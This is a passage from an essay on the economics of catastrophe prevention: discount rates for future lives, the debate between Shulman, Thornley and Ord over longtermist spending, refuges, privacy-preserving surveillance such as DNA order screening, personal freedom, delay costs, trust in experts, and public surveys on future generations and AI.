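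Nordhaus set the rate of impatience at 1.5 percent, to match the returns people demand on their savings. A government that ignores those returns may choose a climate project that pays 2 percent over an investment that pays 5, and leave future generations poorer. Other economists, including Kenneth Arrow, objected to assuming no impatience at all, because a small permanent gain for endless generations could then oblige the present one to give up most of its income.

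Freeman and Groom treat discount rates of both 0 and 0.5 percent as plausible, and keep 0.5 partly because there is little good evidence of what society prefers. For deaths in different generations, the case for zero seems stronger, because people who are impatient about their own lives bear the consequences themselves, while a government that applies their impatience to later generations imposes the consequences on others. Limiting how much one generation must sacrifice answers Arrow's objection better than giving later lives less weight.

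### When growth stops being a reason

The growth argument for discounting is less controversial, but it applies to money. Richer people usually pay more to avoid a given risk of death, so saving a life doesn't lose value as people get richer, the way an extra dollar does. Britain has therefore used a lower discount rate, 1.5 percent, for health. Freeman and Groom would instead convert health into money and let the value of health rise by about 2 percent a year, which gives nearly the same result.

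Nobody knows how fast the economy will grow, and this uncertainty favours lower discount rates for distant years. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent. A harm of $1 trillion in 200 years then counts as either $137 billion or $58 million today, an average of about $68 billion. A single rate of 1.35 percent would give the same figure, whereas the halfway rate of 3 percent would give $2.7 billion. Britain has used declining rates since 2003. For effects more than 125 years away, Freeman and Groom recommend a separate analysis of people's welfare, because the effect of small errors in the rate becomes too large.

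If we should spend less on future people because they will be richer, we should spend more on protection for times when people are poorer. A pandemic vaccine factory is most useful in a crisis, when each pound matters more. Freeman and Groom call such projects "social insurance" and propose a discount rate of 1.5 percent for them, compared with 3 percent for most projects. A benefit of £100 million in 30 years would then count as £64 million instead of £41 million. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), from Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, adds flood defences and public health.

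In autumn 2026 the Treasury cut its main rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. It accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The cut raises the value of a benefit 30 years away by about 16 percent. The special rate would raise that value by 80 percent, but under the proposal each project would need the Treasury's consent to use the rate.

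The United States has moved the other way. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that the Biden administration replaced the standard discount rates of 3 and 7 percent with 2 percent in 2023, and that President Trump then ordered officials to restore the 2003 guidance. That guidance does let agencies show additional results at a lower rate when a rule affects later generations.

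High discount rates explain little of the underfunding of pandemic vaccines or secure software, because most of the benefit would come within a few decades. Shulman and Thornley's proposed programme against global catastrophes passed a cost-benefit test at a 7 percent discount rate, given their estimates of the risk. Discounting matters much more for work on nuclear waste, climate change and other problems where the main benefits of acting are a century away.

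### People who may never be born

A discount rate sets how much gains and losses to future people count, assuming those people will exist. Human extinction would prevent them from ever living. Many longtermists regard that as an enormous loss, because the future could contain a huge number of good lives. Others think nobody is harmed by never being born, so extinction is bad mainly because of the people it kills.

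Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need to settle this, because the interests of people alive today justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments now do. They also think the best-known longtermist argument would justify too much spending. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future, and a project would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. It would save a million future lives on average. At the US government's figure of $11.8 million a life, the project would be worth $11.8 trillion, more than a third of a year's national income. A government that reasoned this way would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it.

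They therefore want governments to apply ordinary cost-benefit tests, and expect this to reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as a longtermist policy would. One reason is that cheap, effective measures, such as work on AI safety, are justified under either approach. Another is that each measure can reduce the benefit of adding the next. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered virus starts to spread, and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys humanity, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first figure, and early warning would halve the second. Whichever measure is adopted first removes half a percentage point, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

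The two policies would still differ. A longtermist one would cost much more, because it would include measures that fail an ordinary test. It would also move some money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics, because nuclear war is much less likely to ruin humanity's prospects permanently than it is to happen. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 percent but the chance that it permanently ruins those prospects at only 0.1 percent.

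The argument also depends on the size of the risk. If Ord's figures are much too high, the expensive measures may fail the ordinary test, and whether to fund them would then depend on how much people care about future generations.

### Refuges and other gifts to the future

Shulman and Thornley see a role for longtermist values in funding projects that would do little for people alive today. Their main example is a refuge, a well-supplied shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization. A refuge for a few thousand people would save almost none of the present population, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if everyone else died, humanity's survival could depend on the people inside.

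Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The US Justice Department did something similar when it assessed a rule on access to buildings and considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. If each American would pay $5 a year for refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley think they should not lobby, even in private, for more than the public would pay.

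A survey may not be able to measure such an amount. The study of birds and oil ponds suggests that people might offer the same $5 for one refuge or for fifty. It is also unclear how much protection refuges would add, since submarines, remote islands and Antarctic stations already keep some people isolated. Refuges would probably help most in a severe pandemic and least against a hostile AI, which could look for survivors.

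### Ord's reply

Ord disagreed that longtermism asks too much. He argued that caring equally about people whenever they live doesn't require vast sacrifices, just as caring equally about people of every race and country doesn't. A longtermist can accept limits on what a government may force people to give up. Ord also pointed out that people can find extinction especially bad for reasons unrelated to the number of future lives. For example, someone might feel bound not to break a chain of some 10,000 generations.

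Ord's own proposals are modest. He estimates that the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its income on the largest risks. He would raise this at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, and suggests 1 percent as a possible long-term target. He thought the 1 percent target was close to Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion, which is about 2 percent of one year's US GDP. They replied that the $400 billion covers ten years, which makes Ord's target about five times as high as theirs.

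Shulman and Thornley also replied that they meant only the argument from the number of future lives. They accept that other longtermist arguments are more moderate, but say a government can't use those to work out how much a project must reduce the risk per billion dollars to be worth funding.

Ord is right that longtermists can stop short of extreme demands without contradicting themselves. But "limits on sacrifice" doesn't give a budget office the figure it needs. For now the disagreement has little practical effect, because spending is far below either target. It would matter if governments had already funded everything that passes the ordinary test.

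### Monitoring and privacy

Some protection conflicts with other things people value, most clearly privacy. In 2019 Bostrom concluded that if a discovery let almost anyone cause mass destruction, states might need to watch everybody closely enough to stop attacks while they were being prepared. He imagined citizens wearing tags monitored by "freedom officers".

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, finds the idea of surveillance close to Orwellian but asks whether it could be designed to protect liberty. He is struck that Apple has far more information about him than the East German secret police had about a typical citizen, yet such companies have done much less harm than he would have predicted in 2000. He doesn't offer them as a model, but he thinks surveillance could be improved a lot, because past systems mostly served a regime and had little outside oversight.

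He calls his proposal "provably beneficial surveillance". It would have to prevent catastrophes while leaving people at least as free as they are now, and would give competing institutions the power and motive to check one another. "Provably" means strong guarantees, including mathematical ones where possible.

Nielsen gives the example of companies that make DNA to order. Members of an industry group, who handle roughly 80 percent of this work, voluntarily compare orders with a list of dangerous pathogens, check who the customers are and report suspicious ones. They also keep records for at least eight years and have no duty to encrypt them, so a thief could learn a great deal about a customer's research.

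Cryptography could reduce that risk. The customer's computer would scramble the sequence before sending it for screening, and the screening service would compare it with a list scrambled the same way, so neither side would learn the other's secrets. The service would keep a scrambled record, and if a new pathogen later appeared, an independent authority could use a key, much like a search warrant, to check whether anyone had ordered it. A project called SecureDNA has built a prototype with some of these features.

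Many people tell Nielsen that widespread surveillance always leads to tyranny. He answers that this can't apply to his proposal, since a system that led to tyranny would not, by definition, be beneficial. That doesn't show that a beneficial system can exist. Whoever holds the key can misuse it, and a later government can change the rules or force the holder to hand it over. The people watching also may not recognize a danger when they see it. A nineteenth-century general visiting the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have had no idea why anyone was purifying uranium.

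Privacy has public benefits too. Nielsen argues that people need it to explore unpopular ideas, and that without it we might not have had Copernicus or Martin Luther King. He calls his own proposal "an idea of last resort". Citizens who refuse to pay for universal monitoring may therefore be weighing its dangers correctly. But their reasons hardly apply to DNA screening, which covers one specialized product, and apply even less to sewage monitoring, where one sample mixes the waste of hundreds of thousands of people.

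### The freedom to refuse protection

For the 1974 model year, US regulators in effect required most new cars to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, partly because a bag of groceries on the seat could set it off. In October 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring it.

The best argument for drivers who object to seat belts comes from John Stuart Mill, who held that society may restrict people to prevent harm to others but not for their own good. Regulators can't know how much each person dislikes wearing a seat belt or a motorcycle helmet. A rule that people resent can also turn them against later, more important rules.

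Mill's principle gives much less support to someone who refuses a vaccine against a contagious disease. Measles vaccine prevents most infections, so refusing it endangers babies too young to be vaccinated. The argument for requiring COVID-19 vaccines was weaker because their protection against infection faded within months, though they continued to protect people well against severe illness.

People's views can change after a law passes. In 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear seat belts. About nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear them, compared with fewer than one in five around 1980. Public campaigns and reminder chimes also contributed to the increase.

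Someone can oppose making people take a vaccine and still want the government to develop it. A belief in personal freedom is a reason to make protection voluntary, but not to leave people without the choice. Voluntary protection is less valuable, however, if fewer people use it.

### The case for speed

Caution causes deaths when it delays something that would save lives. If a new drug would save 10,000 people a year, testing it for two more years leads to 20,000 avoidable deaths unless the tests reveal a serious problem. These deaths get little attention because nobody can name the people the drug would have saved.

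Nielsen adds that predictions of disaster have a poor record. He grew up worried about the ozone hole, acid rain, overpopulation and nuclear war, and many of his teachers expected hundreds of millions of deaths. People dealt with several of these dangers in ways few had predicted. He now sees "a type of hubris in pessimism", because people who know of no solution easily assume that none exists.

The record of past warnings about disasters is less reassuring than it seems. Governments dealt with the ozone hole and acid rain by limiting the pollution that caused them, so these cases support acting on warnings. The record also can't include a prediction of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

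Nielsen first wanted to slow AI down, but has become more sympathetic to developing powerful technology and safety together, as long as safety keeps up. Speed and protection are often compatible. For example, developing a vaccine faster protects people sooner. The two conflict mainly when protection requires delay, as with testing an AI model before its release. Enthusiasm for speed therefore explains weak rules better than it explains small research budgets.

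### Reasons to distrust experts

In 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu, and US health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no epidemic followed. Several hundred of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis, and officials stopped the programme that December. In February 2020 the US surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks, and five weeks later the CDC advised people to cover their faces.

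Experts on new dangers also have less evidence than experts on old ones. Nielsen writes that there are no real experts on superintelligence because it doesn't exist yet, just as there were no experts on cars in the eighteenth century. He thinks people judge such risks largely by intuitions from their training. Physicists have seen simple ingredients produce an atomic bomb, while economists have seen societies adapt to scarcity, so they can disagree about the same argument. A voter who notices this has good reason not to accept either group's estimate as fact.

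But preparing for a danger can be right even if the danger never appears. In 1976 the government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for signs that the virus was spreading, as some scientists urged. That would have required much less trust from the public.

Distrust is also less common than one might expect from the arguments over COVID-19. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in 2023, then rose to 76 percent in 2024. A determined minority can still block a programme, especially with allies in government.

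### What surveys show about future people

Some studies suggest that people give future lives little weight. Maureen Cropper and colleagues (1994) asked Americans to choose between programmes that would save lives now and ones that would save more lives later. The typical respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years. That implies a discount rate of about 7 percent a year over 25 years and 4 percent a year over 100 years.

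Some of those who chose the present said that society would find another way to save people in the future, so they may have been optimistic about technology rather than indifferent to later generations. In 2003 Shane Frederick found that the result depends heavily on how the question is worded. When he asked in other ways, many people valued present and future lives about equally.

Views about extinction also change easily. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 study in which Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people whether human extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed most people but not all. Only 23 percent said it would. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. People don't seem firmly convinced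 that future generations are unimportant. But agreeing that extinction is uniquely bad requires no sacrifice, and the study doesn't show what anyone would give up to prevent it.

### What the public thinks about AI

In opinion polls, far more Americans say AI is developing too fast than too slowly. Public enthusiasm for speed is therefore a poor explanation for weak AI rules in the United States. The enthusiasm of investors and developers, who have more influence over the pace, may matter more.

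Such polls don't show that most Americans want to spend more on AI safety. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs, schools or electricity bills. A person who worries about catastrophe may prefer a ban to a research programme, or want AI companies to pay. The polls also don't measure how strongly people feel, or whether they would vote against a politician who did nothing.

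Setting spending priorities involves considering what something costs and what else the money could buy. A better survey might tell people that an extra $10 billion for AI safety would cost each American about $30, then ask whether they would rather spend the money on pandemic vaccines, hospitals or themselves. Even then, most respondents would have to guess how much safety the $10 billion would buy, and specialists can't yet tell them.
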